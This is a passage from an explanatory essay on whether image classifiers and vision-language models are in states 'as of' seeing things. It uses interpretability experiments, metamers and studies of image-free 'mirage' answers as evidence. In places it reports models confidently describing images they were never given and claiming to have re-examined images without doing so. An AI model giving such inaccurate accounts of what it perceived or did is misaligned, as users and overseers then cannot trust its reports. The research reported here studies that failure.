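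The theorem does little to weaken the engineer's claim about unit D, because the mapping only reads one unit and compares it with a threshold. The swaps, like the counts, should use photographs that were not used to choose unit D. The engineer can also run the same 800 swaps on the best dog unit from the random-weight copy of the classifier. If swaps using photographs of cats and dogs in snow, or pencil drawings of them, also scored near 0.55, the engineer would have good reason to expect unit D to affect the label on untested pictures.

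## Checking the description against the model's errors on unusual images

On ordinary photographs, the descriptions "dog", "dog or fox" and "furry animal with a pointed muzzle" lead to nearly the same predictions about unit D. The predictions differ more on unusual pictures, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who claims that unit D's state is as of a dog should therefore be able to predict which pictures without dogs will activate it.

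The word "dog" alone doesn't make such a prediction. It tells us when the state would be accurate, and a determined defender could call every awkward response an error. The description becomes testable only with an account of how the unit detects dogs. If it does so by their overall look, it should make mistakes about statues of dogs and not about patterned carpets. The engineer should write these predictions down before looking at any results, do the same for each rival description, and choose pictures on which the rivals disagree:

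| Pictures | Dog, by overall look | Furry animal with a pointed muzzle | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on lawns | High | High | High |
| Hairless dogs indoors | High | Low | Low |
| Lifelike stone dogs indoors | High | Low | Low |
| Opossums in snow | Low | High | Low |
| Empty lawns | Low | Low | High |

The engineer then runs the pictures and compares. Suppose that one description predicts that the unit fires for a share *a* of some kind of picture, and a rival predicts a share *b*. If the unit fires for *k* pictures out of *n*, the result favours *a* over *b* by a factor of

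(*a*/*b*)^*k* × ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))^(*n* − *k*)

When *a* equals *b*, the factor is 1 however many pictures the engineer collects, so more pictures of dogs on lawns would not help distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose "dog" predicts that the unit fires for a hairless dog with probability 0.9, and "furry animal with a pointed muzzle" predicts 0.2. If the unit fires for 7 out of 10 hairless dogs, the factor is 4.5⁷ × 0.125³, or about 73 in favour of "dog". This assumes ten different dogs, because ten pictures of the same dog provide little more evidence than one. The observed rate of 0.7 is also below the 0.9 that "dog" predicts, so some other description might fit better than both.

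When the classifier labels a picture "dog" and there is no dog, there are three possible explanations. The state may have been as of a dog and wrong, which is misperception. The state may have had different content, so that it was never about dogs as people understand them. Or the error may have come later, in the step that picks the label, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. The label is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart the engineer also has to record unit D's value and vary the picture.

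### Faces in objects

An electrical outlet can look like a face, an effect psychologists call face pareidolia. People who notice the likeness still know that nobody is there. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) introduced a dataset of such objects and found that a leading face detector did badly on them. Training the detector further on animal faces removed roughly half of the shortfall, which suggests that its original states were about human faces in particular.

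Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used this dataset to find out what a model's answer "human" depends on. They asked six models to sort face-like regions of photographs into human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. For 400 regions that annotators had read as non-human faces, they made three controls from the same photograph: a piece of the background, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of its average colour. A model that answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement should do so less often for the controls. These are the percentages of "human" answers:

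| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Vision transformer without text | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the column for face-like regions, but the controls show that their answers have different causes. LLaVA-1.5's answer depends on the arrangement, so there is some support for saying it was in a state as of a face. There is less support for "as of a human face", because it also answered "human" for nearly half of the faces that people see as animal faces. Qwen2-VL answered "human" even with no image, and when asked to describe 20 plain patches, it described a person every time. Its answers to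 those patches came from the wording of the prompt and its training on text, so they are not evidence of a visual state as of a face.

CLIP classifies an image by choosing the category text that matches it best. In the test, the text for "other" was "none of the above", which gives an image little to match. Chen and colleagues also tried four texts per category, including concrete descriptions of things that aren't faces. The smaller CLIP model's "human" rate for shuffled regions then fell from 86 to 22 per cent, while its rate for intact regions rose from 18.8 to 36.2 per cent. CLIP computes an image's vector without using the category texts, so its internal state for each picture was the same in both tests. Many of the "human" answers for shuffled regions were therefore errors in the later step of matching the vector to a text.

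The wording of a question can also hide a real dependence on the picture. When the question mentioned a possible face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96 per cent of the regions and for every plain patch. All six models are small by today's standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest current systems, but the same controls could be used with them.

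Chen and colleagues used only the models' answers. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) studied the activations of five convolutional networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks. They used 32 pictures each of real faces, face-like objects and matching ordinary objects. For each layer, they measured how closely the activations fitted two patterns, one in which face-like objects group with faces and one in which they group with ordinary objects. In a network trained only to identify individual people, the correlation with the face pattern never exceeded 0.12, while that with the object pattern reached 0.58. In a network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects, the correlations peaked at 0.25 for the face pattern and 0.36 for the object pattern.

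Gupta and Dobs then covered parts of each picture to find which parts led a network to classify a face-like object as a face. Only the network trained on both tasks relied on the "eyes" more when classifying the picture as a face than when classifying it as an object. In a network trained only on objects, the "eyes" contributed more to the object classification. The evidence for misperception is therefore strongest for the network trained on both tasks, because its state partly resembled its state for real faces and depended on the parts that people use. The engineer could run the same test on the fox by covering its muzzle and ears in turn and recording unit D's value.

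An orderly internal pattern does not always correspond to something in the picture. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave pure noise to the image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 and found that their activations formed smooth patterns across the image. They say this differs from seeing faces in objects. The patterns are not of any object, so it would be a mistake to look for one that they are "as of" seeing.

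These patterns also affected how well a standard method could find objects in ordinary photographs. The method groups image patches by how similar their activations are. In one DINOv3 model, 2 per cent of the directions in the activation space accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and the method located an object correctly in 42.5 per cent of the images in one dataset. After Lin and colleagues scaled those directions down, it succeeded in 68.1 per cent. The state already contained information about objects that the method had failed to extract.

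### Ducks that are also rabbits

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either animal, so neither answer is wrong. It can show whether a model settles on one reading in its image encoder or afterwards. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLaVA models on the drawing and on 50 generated images that show different animals when turned. A slight rotation of the drawing changed the preferred answer from duck to rabbit.

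The models nearly always named one animal. For the generated images, one LLaVA model assigned a probability of at most about 10 per cent to answers naming several animals, compared with at least 98 per cent when a duck and a rabbit stood side by side. A hint that the animal's name starts with "r" made "rabbit" more likely for the ambiguous drawing, but had almost no effect when the picture showed only a duck. So the hint influenced which of the readings supported by the picture the model chose, but did not create a reading by itself.

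Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for both readings inside the encoder of another LLaVA model. Agate used a sparse autoencoder and unambiguous pictures to find 15 features for each reading, then checked which were active for ambiguous images. Both sets counted as active for 50 of 69 images, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, although the model captioned nearly all of those 12 as ducks. Pushing the encoder's state towards "rabbit" changed a third of the captions to describe a rabbit. For seven images that show either a young or an old woman, no push made the model settle on either, although both sets of features were active. Agate concludes that this model settles on a reading after the image encoder has finished.

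The count of 50 is weaker evidence than it looks because of where Agate set the threshold. Agate used the median activation for pictures of the opposite kind, so about half of the plain duck pictures would also pass as containing a rabbit. If each of the 12 images had the same even chance of passing, all 12 would pass about 1 time in 4,000, but that assumes the images are independent, and these are versions of a single figure. Agate leaves a comparison with randomly chosen features to later work. The steering results don't depend on the threshold in the same way, and they are better evidence that the encoder's state alone doesn't determine the caption.

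The fox could be a similar case. The engineer should look for a unit that responds to foxes and compare its value with unit D's. If both are high and the final step gives unit D more weight, the layer held evidence for both animals. "As of a dog" would then describe the layer poorly, even if it suited unit D, and the labeling error would have arisen in the final step.

### Changes that people don't notice

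Altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice can change the label a network gives it. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the known differences between networks and human perception. A description such as "dog, by overall look" predicts that unit D's activation will stay high when a photograph of a dog is altered in this way, because the dog looks the same to us.

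If unit D's activation stays high while the label changes, the description still stands and the error occurs later in the network. If the activation falls, unit D was responding at least partly to something that people don't see. Feather and colleagues explain that small changes to an image can make a network's activations at an internal stage match those for a picture from another category, while people still see the original object. Such images are more informative because they can rule out a later error. If a picture of a cat produced a dog's activations throughout unit D's layer, the error would have to occur in that layer or earlier.

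Unit D's response might still reflect either misperception or different content. If the unseen detail also distinguishes dogs from other animals in the training photographs, the unit may have been tracking that detail all along, and its content may differ from what we supposed. If the detail has no connection with dogs in those photographs, misperception is more plausible. Engineers can also train a network on altered images with their original labels. This makes the network less vulnerable to such alterations, though researchers still debate why. If unit D still fires for dogs after this training but no longer responds to the alterations, the network did not need that sensitivity to detect dogs. This is indirect evidence about the original unit, because the training also changes the unit.

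### Written words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing, including one that responds to Spider-Man in all three forms. It also reports that CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple.

Suppose unit D belonged to CLIP and fired for the word "dog" on a garden gate. This would count against the description "furry animal with a pointed muzzle", since the written word doesn't look like one. It would also partly answer the worry that the unit represents only the look of a dog, because the word is a quite different kind of evidence for a dog. But someone who reads "dog" on a gate thinks of dogs without seeming to see one. So the response to the word would make it more plausible that unit D's content involves dogs, but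 less plausible that its state is as of *seeing* a dog.

CLIP's mistake about the apple may arise after it has encoded the image. CLIP chooses between category texts, and a written "iPod" may match the text "iPod" well even if the image's vector also carries the information that there is an apple. The engineer could add a category such as "an apple with a label that reads iPod". If CLIP chose it, the state had kept the fruit and the word apart, and the original list of categories had forced the mistake. Misperception would be more likely if a vision-language model using the same encoder described the iPod's screen. If unit D responded equally to photographs of dogs, the written word "dog", and pictures of leads and kennels, "something to do with dogs" would describe its content better.

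### Noise that the network treats as a dog

Two different stimuli are metamers for an observer who cannot tell them apart, as when two mixtures of light look the same colour. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of the network. Then they asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

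They did this for ten standard object-recognition networks, with about 20 people in each experiment. Most metamers for early stages looked like the original photographs. For the latest stages, people did little better than guess, and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as accurately as they did the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture, so texture bias does not explain the failure.

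In these networks each stage depends only on the one before it, so once the noise and the photograph produce the same activations at one stage, they do so at every later stage, which rules out a later error. If the photograph shows a dog and unit D is in the matched stage, the noise produces the same value in unit D as the photograph does, and the later stages respond as they would to the dog.

Someone who thinks the network misperceives the noise can point out that training contained no such noise, so the network never had a chance to learn that it isn't a dog. On this view the state is as of a dog and is wrong. One reason to think the state has some other content is that other networks generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, so whatever the noise and the dog have in common seems to be peculiar to one network's weights. Feather and colleagues consider whether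 each person might have such peculiarities too, which nobody can check without far better access to the brain. They doubt that recognition systems must have them, because some changes to training and design reduced them considerably.

The stages before the matched one could help to decide whether the network misperceives the noise metamer as a dog, since their activations generally differ between the photograph and the metamer. If earlier detectors for ears and muzzles fire for the metamer, the network is responding as though the picture contained parts of a dog, which supports misperception. If those detectors don't fire but unit D is still high, the description "as of a dog" explains very little.

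Later results show that noise-like images are only some of the images that produce a given state. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports that metamers made for several networks at once can look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched differently for images that a network treats alike. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far more accurately than they recognised metamers, even though these images were further from the original photographs. The engineer therefore can't tell from a few metamers how much of what unit D responds to would look like a dog to a person.

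Resistance to small image changes isn't enough evidence either. Training on altered images made metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, *P* = 0.099). An engineer who wants to know whether unit D's state corresponds to what people see as a dog therefore needs to test both its resistance to small changes and whether people can recognise its metamers.

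### Squares with a missing pixel

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, draw a much broader conclusion from errors. They compare recognition to working out what is in a sealed box. A thermometer on the outside can distinguish ice from water, but you have to open the box to find out which way up a coin is lying. They think most image classification is like telling ice from water, because surface cues such as fur are enough. If a model still classified images correctly when such cues were useless, they would take that as evidence that it sees the object in a meaningful sense.

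The test images are *N* × *N* grids of random black and white pixels with a central square outline whose sides are *N*/2 pixels long. Half of the outlines are closed and half have one pixel flipped. Convolutional networks distinguished closed squares from pure noise at least 99.9 per cent of the time. They also detected the flipped pixel almost perfectly in small images, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The largest convolutional network failed at *N* = 61 with 5,000 training images of each kind and at *N* = 209 with 40,000. Vision transformers failed at smaller sizes, with *N* at 89 or below. Accuracy on the training images often stayed near 100 per cent after accuracy on new images had collapsed, so the networks had memorised examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

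This is a well-designed application of the error test. "Closed square" and "square outline" lead to the same predictions when the alternative is pure noise, but to different predictions when a pixel is missing. The results favour "square outline" for large images, but they don't show that the networks fail to see the square. When *N* is 200, the outline has 396 pixels, and a person who overlooked one flipped pixel would still see a square. Peng and colleagues did not test people, so it is also unclear whether humans would pass.

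Their theoretical explanation also has a gap. They define the "syntactic distance" between two images by comparing the operations that turn one into the other with the operations that turn it back. If the operations are the same in both directions, the distance is zero, and Peng and colleagues argue that local cues are then not a reliable way to tell the images apart. But if the operation is flipping a pixel, the distance between *any* two black-and-white images of the same size is zero, because flipping the pixels where they differ turns either one into the other. That includes a closed square and pure noise, which the networks told apart almost perfectly. A simple rule also solves the hard task, since the outline is always in the same place and is closed exactly when all its pixels match. The networks failed to learn this rule from tens of thousands of examples, which is a weakness, but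 it doesn't show that they can't learn the concept of a closed square.

If a network passed at every size, that would be good evidence that its label depends on whether the outline is closed. Peng and colleagues move from this to the claim that the network "sees" by treating seeing, describing and classifying as tightly linked, an idea they take from Wittgenstein. Blindsight makes this link doubtful, because people with blindsight can respond correctly to things they report not seeing.

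## Comparing internal states with what vision-language models say

A classifier can output only a label, but a vision-language model can answer "There is a dog on the lawn", and it is tempting to let that sentence settle what the model sees. Suppose the engineer reuses the classifier's network, without its last layer, as the image encoder of a vision-language model. For each photograph, the engineer can now compare the encoder's state with the model's answer:

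| | The answer mentions a dog | The answer mentions no dog |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder has a state as of a dog | "As of a dog" fits the encoder, and the whole model too if the answer depends on that state | "As of a dog" may fit the encoder, but the rest of the model lost or ignored the information |
| The encoder has no such state | The answer came from elsewhere, such as the question's wording. "As of a dog" fits only if a later part of the model has such a state | Nothing supports "as of a dog" |

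A low value in unit D doesn't prove that the encoder has no such state, because other units may carry the same content. A caption that leaves out the dog also differs from the answer "no" to the question "Is there a dog?", since a caption always leaves most things out. When the state and the answer agree, the agreement may be a coincidence, which the engineer can check by ablating or steering unit D.

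### Descriptions of images that were not there

Vision-language models often describe images they have not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and submitted them with no image attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked to identify the tissue in a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited features of the missing slide. Gemini-3-Pro answered that there were exactly 98 people in a crowd.

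On average, the models gave confident answers of this kind more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding a common test instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. GPT-5 checked only whether the answers mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident one-word answer would count as a mirage even if it described nothing.

A later study, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter judge and found similar rates in other models. It asked ten open models 1,000 questions with a black image, with a wrong image of the right kind, and with an unrelated image. The judge had a caption of the supplied image, and did not count an answer as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or correctly described an unrelated image. The models still produced mirages in 45 to 88 per cent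 of cases. They included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the leading systems' rates may differ.

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with and without the images. They defined

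mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 43.8 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent with images, so its mirage score was 71 per cent. The measure doesn't correct for guessing. These questions had five options, so random answers would have been right 20 per cent of the time and given a mirage score of 33 per cent. If we subtract 20 points from both accuracies, GPT-5.1 still kept 57 per cent of its above-chance accuracy.

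In the most extreme case, the researchers took a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image input, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written by people. This model could not have been in a visual state as of a collapsed lung, so neither a correct answer nor a convincing account of the X-ray is enough to show that a model was in one.

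Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the questions without images. In one, they didn't mention the missing image. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On one benchmark, it was lower in 23 subject categories and higher in five. They infer that the model has two ways of operating, and that it behaves as though it had an image when nobody mentions that the image is missing. But the second prompt also asked for a written reason, and it may have just made the model more cautious. The drop shows that the wording affects accuracy, but, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish what happens inside the model.

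### Whether the model is in a state as of seeing something

Suppose the engineer asks "What animal is in this photo?" without attaching a photo, and the model answers "A brown dog lying on a lawn". In the usual design, the image encoder has nothing to process, so any state as of seeing a dog must be in the language model. If it has such a state, the case resembles hallucination. Otherwise, the model is only continuing the text with a likely reply to such a question.

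The answers alone may not be able to decide this. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without the right image answers as if it had filled in a likely one. They write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as an average over possible images *v*:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p*(*v* | *q*)

If the weights *p*(*v* | *q*) match how often each image accompanies the question, the sum equals *p*(*a* | *q*). A model trained only on the questions and answers would also learn *p*(*a* | *q*). So a model that imagined likely images could give each answer the same probability as a model that only continued text.

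Ahmed and colleagues' account of why mirages arise is compatible with both. They prove that the best model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses them, if the questions give most of the answers away:

loss without images − loss with images = *I*(answer; image | question)

If the answer to "What animal is on the lawn?" is "dog" nine times out of ten in training and "cat" otherwise, the image adds at most 0.47 bits of information about the answer. Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't penalise a model for answering confidently when the image is blank. When the researchers added such examples and trained the models to decline, mirages for black images disappeared, and the overall rate fell to between 3 and 18 per cent. However, across four training runs, one model also declined to answer about 4 to 25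 per cent of questions with the right image. The image encoder's weights stayed the same throughout, which suggests that the original fault lay after the encoder, and that the encoder was not in a state as of the object in the question.

To decide whether the language model is imagining or continuing text, the engineer would have to examine its state before it produces the first word of the answer. Details that neither the question nor the first words of the answer mention are more informative than a direction for "dog", since a model about to write "dog" needs some such state anyway. The engineer could use real photographs to train probes for where the animal is in the frame, what colour it is and what is behind it, and then apply them to the runs without a photo. If these details were already settled, and changing the background in the model's state changed what the model later said about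 it, there would be good reason to describe the state as "as of" a scene with a dog. If each detail appeared only as the model wrote the words for it, "continuing text" would be the better description.

An experiment by Asadi and colleagues gives a little support to the second possibility. For each of five kinds of medical image, they asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose a non-existent image, changing only the random seed. The diagnoses varied, and serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attack were common. Since the prompt was identical each time, the model's state before the first word should have been practically the same, so that state did not determine a single diagnosis. A definite state might still form while the model writes out its reasoning, so the engineer should repeat the measurement as the model answers.

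In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of mirages in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They gave the models images and looked for answers that might not depend on them. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and not mirage-like if the model responded that it couldn't answer without the image. They then paired mirage-like answers with answers that were not, where both answers in a pair came from rewordings of the same question about the same image. Linear probes on the language model's main activations distinguished the two kinds of answer 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, somewhat more often than a classifier that used only the words of the answers.

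The researchers hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other it constructs a "spurious image" internally. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a radiology benchmark whose questions are hard to answer from the text. This evidence is indirect, because the probes detect whether an answer is mirage-like and do not compare the model's internal state with one that a real image produces. The researchers found no sign of mirages in the image encoder, but they could not have found one in the paired examples, because both questions in a pair came with the same image and an encoder that processes only the image would be in the same state for both. They leave interventions to later work.

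### Information that is lost before the answer

The opposite case is a model that encodes something but doesn't report it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of the models' own image encoders. One of the six tasks was to say which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. Fu and colleagues found that the models often did no better than chance, although the encoders had the information needed. Probes at every later layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information persisted through the language model. The models' answers also resembled those they give without an image. The researchers attribute the failure to the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations.

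For the point-matching task, it may still be too strong to say that the encoder represents which points correspond. The readout has to compare the points to get an answer, and perhaps nothing in the model makes that comparison. The results are evidence that the information is available in a usable format but that the model doesn't use it.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four families of vision-language models became more accurate, with no further training, when the image regions their deeper layers attended to were highlighted. So at least some of the wrong answers were not due to missing evidence.

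Comparisons between models with nearly identical image encoders support the same conclusion. In *The Perceptual Observatory*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which combine such encoders with different language models. Each model had to pick, from four images, the one showing the same face as an example. The smallest model was right 34 per cent of the time, the middle one 78 per cent and the largest 51 per cent. An engineer who judged the encoders by these answers would have rated them very differently despite their similarity.

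A language model can also add to what the encoder supplies. Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied this in three CLIP-based models by blocking parts of the attention computation (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). If a language model can make up for weak visual features, the encoder might represent only fur, a muzzle and a lead, and the language model might combine them into a state as of a dog. An engineer who finds no dog state in the encoder should therefore check the language model's layers before concluding that the whole model has none.

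### When the answer follows knowledge instead of the picture

Some wrong answers are too systematic to come from a blurred or incomplete state. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. They report an average accuracy of 17.05 per cent across seven kinds of subject, because the models tended to give the usual number. Instructions to double-check or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Longer reasoning raised it to about 40 per cent, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it.

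Such an answer could mean either that the model's visual state was as of three stripes, or that the state carried information about the fourth stripe but the answer didn't reflect it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tried to distinguish these explanations using pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Three models got almost none of the leg counts right. The researchers trained a separate system to redraw each picture using only the vectors that the language model's final layer had computed for the image. They trained it on ordinary pictures, so it had no examples that could teach it to add legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93 to 98 per cent of them.

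This is strong evidence that information about the extra leg reached the language model. It does not show that the answer could draw on those particular vectors, because a standard transformer does not use the final layer's vectors for the image to produce later words. It uses vectors from the layers below, which must also have contained the information, though perhaps in a less convenient form. Also, people counted the legs, and a state may preserve the layout of five legs, much as a photograph does, without representing that there are five. So there is good support here for saying that the model encodes a picture of a five-legged dog, but saying that it is in a state as of a dog with five legs requires evidence that some part of the model represents the number.

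Li and colleagues also tested whether models could follow instructions about which source to use. Their benchmark has 3,049 altered images, each paired with a sentence that states the same false fact. When told to follow the evidence, six models did so 45.7 per cent of the time for images and 73.9 per cent for sentences. When told to ignore it, they succeeded 68.9 and 69.5 per cent of the time, respectively. They obeyed both instructions for the same image only 14.7 per cent of the time. Setting the models' states along one learned direction raised this to 37.7 per cent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9 per cent. The learned direction worked without any instruction in the prompt, so the original models already contained visual information that could affect their answers.

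A model's answer can also follow the picture when the question calls for general knowledge. The models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) had to answer from general knowledge while being shown an altered picture. Five models were right 86 to 96 per cent of the time when the picture and the facts agreed, but only 18 to 56 per cent when the two conflicted, because the models reported what the picture showed. The engineer therefore can't correct for the influence of general knowledge by assuming that it always overrides the picture.

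One simple check is to change the picture so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with classic visual illusions, and many models kept the answer that fitted the original. If a model calls two lines equal both before and after one is lengthened, its answers are not evidence of how its visual state presents the lines.

### Correct answers from misread pictures

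A model can answer a question about a picture correctly even when it describes the picture wrongly. For example, it may miscount the triangles in a puzzle and still choose the correct next shape. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) collected 150 visual logic puzzles and examined the written reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. When the model answered correctly, its reasoning contained at least one mistake about what was in the picture in 29 per cent of cases, and had no errors of any kind in 54.8 per cent.

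The mistakes were in the model's written reasoning, which is itself a report, so they don't show that the model misperceived these pictures. Models often encode information that they fail to report, so some of the correct answers may have come from accurate internal states that the model then described badly. To tell misperception from bad description, the engineer would need to probe the model for the number of triangles, then change that part of its state and see whether the answer changed.

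### How much a report counts

A report supports an "as of" description to the extent that the model would be unlikely to give it without the state. The engineer can estimate this with the same kind of ratio as for rival descriptions of unit D:

*p*(report | state) / *p*(report | no state)

Suppose the engineer asks "What breed is the dog?" and the model mentions a dog in 98 per cent of its answers when unit D is high and 80 per cent when it is low. The ratio of these rates is about 1.2, so a mention of a dog is hardly evidence that unit D is high. If the engineer asks "What is in this picture?" instead, the rates might be 90 and 3 per cent. The ratio is then 30, and a mention of a dog is good evidence that unit D is high. If the model mentions no dog in answer to this question, the ratio is 0.10/0.97, or about one tenth, which is considerable evidence against unit D being high.

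These ratios don't carry over from one property to another. If a model almost never mentions an extra leg, whether or not its internal state represents one, then its failure to mention the leg is no evidence either way. Asking the model whether it looked doesn't help much either. In its review of earlier work, *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim to have re-examined an image without doing so.

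Even if the language model's reports of a dog are reliable, unit D might represent furry animals with pointed muzzles rather than dogs. The language model might supply the word "dog" because most such animals in its training were dogs. To test this, the engineer could ask about the fox's muzzle, tail and size, then swap unit D's value and see which answers change. If only the animal's name changes, that is evidence that unit D represents dogs rather than those features. Unit D has the same value for the fox photograph in both systems, so the original classifier's inability to answer these questions is no reason to deny that its state was as of a dog.

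## Whether the description states a fact or is only a useful way of speaking

Suppose the tests so far show that unit D carries information about dogs, that swapping its value often changes the label, and, from the training record, that training worked against its firing for foxes. The engineer writes that unit D represents dogs and was wrong about the fox. Philosophers who accept these results still disagree about what the engineer's sentence adds to them. It might state a fact about the unit, pick out a pattern that helps with prediction, or put a mathematical fact in convenient words, and some philosophers would advise the engineer to drop it.

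### Representations as things that researchers observe

Realists take the sentence at face value and hold that the state has that content whether or not anyone describes it. Nicholas Shea, whose theory allows learning to supply functions, defends such a view. He holds that content explains why a system succeeds at its task when its states are correct and fails when they aren't. The classifier labels most dogs correctly because its later layers respond to a high value in unit D in a way that suits dogs. It mislabelled the fox because those layers responded the same way when there was no dog.

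Realists usually argue that we have good reason to posit representations. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists no longer need to posit them, because they observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. They compare the case to an old dispute about whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or consist of separate cells. Better stains and microscopes settled it, and scientists could check those techniques without first taking a side. For a signal to be a sensory representation, Thomson and Piccinini require that

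1. it carries information about something outside the system,
2. a range of similar signals corresponds systematically to a range of similar external states, and
3. the system uses the signals to guide its behaviour.

Unit D meets the first criterion. It meets the third if producing a label counts as behaviour, which is debatable because the classifier doesn't act on dogs. The engineer hasn't tested the second. Curve detectors meet it easily, because as a curve turns, activity shifts from the unit for one slant to the unit for the next. For unit D, the engineer would have to show either that its value varies gradually with something about dogs, such as how much of the dog is in view, or that neighbouring states in the layer correspond to similar animals.

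One weakness of the comparison with nerve cells is that a recording shows only a signal, what it correlates with and what it affects. To conclude that the signal represents something, Thomson and Piccinini rely on a definition from teleosemantics, which requires the system to have the function of producing the signal to carry that information. They could reply that all observation depends on some theory, and that recording the electrical pulses of nerves depended on Ohm's law. But nobody in the dispute about nerves doubted Ohm's law, whereas their opponents do doubt the definition of representation. Thomson and Piccinini also don't offer an account of *mental* representation, which would have to cover thoughts about unicorns and numbers. If they are right, unit D may represent dogs in the way that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge, but it doesn't follow that anything is thinking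 about dogs.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett tried to find a position between realism about content and the view that content depends on the interpreter. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants given those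 beliefs.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great variety is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He holds that whether the strategy works is an objective matter, although only someone who adopts it can discern the beliefs.

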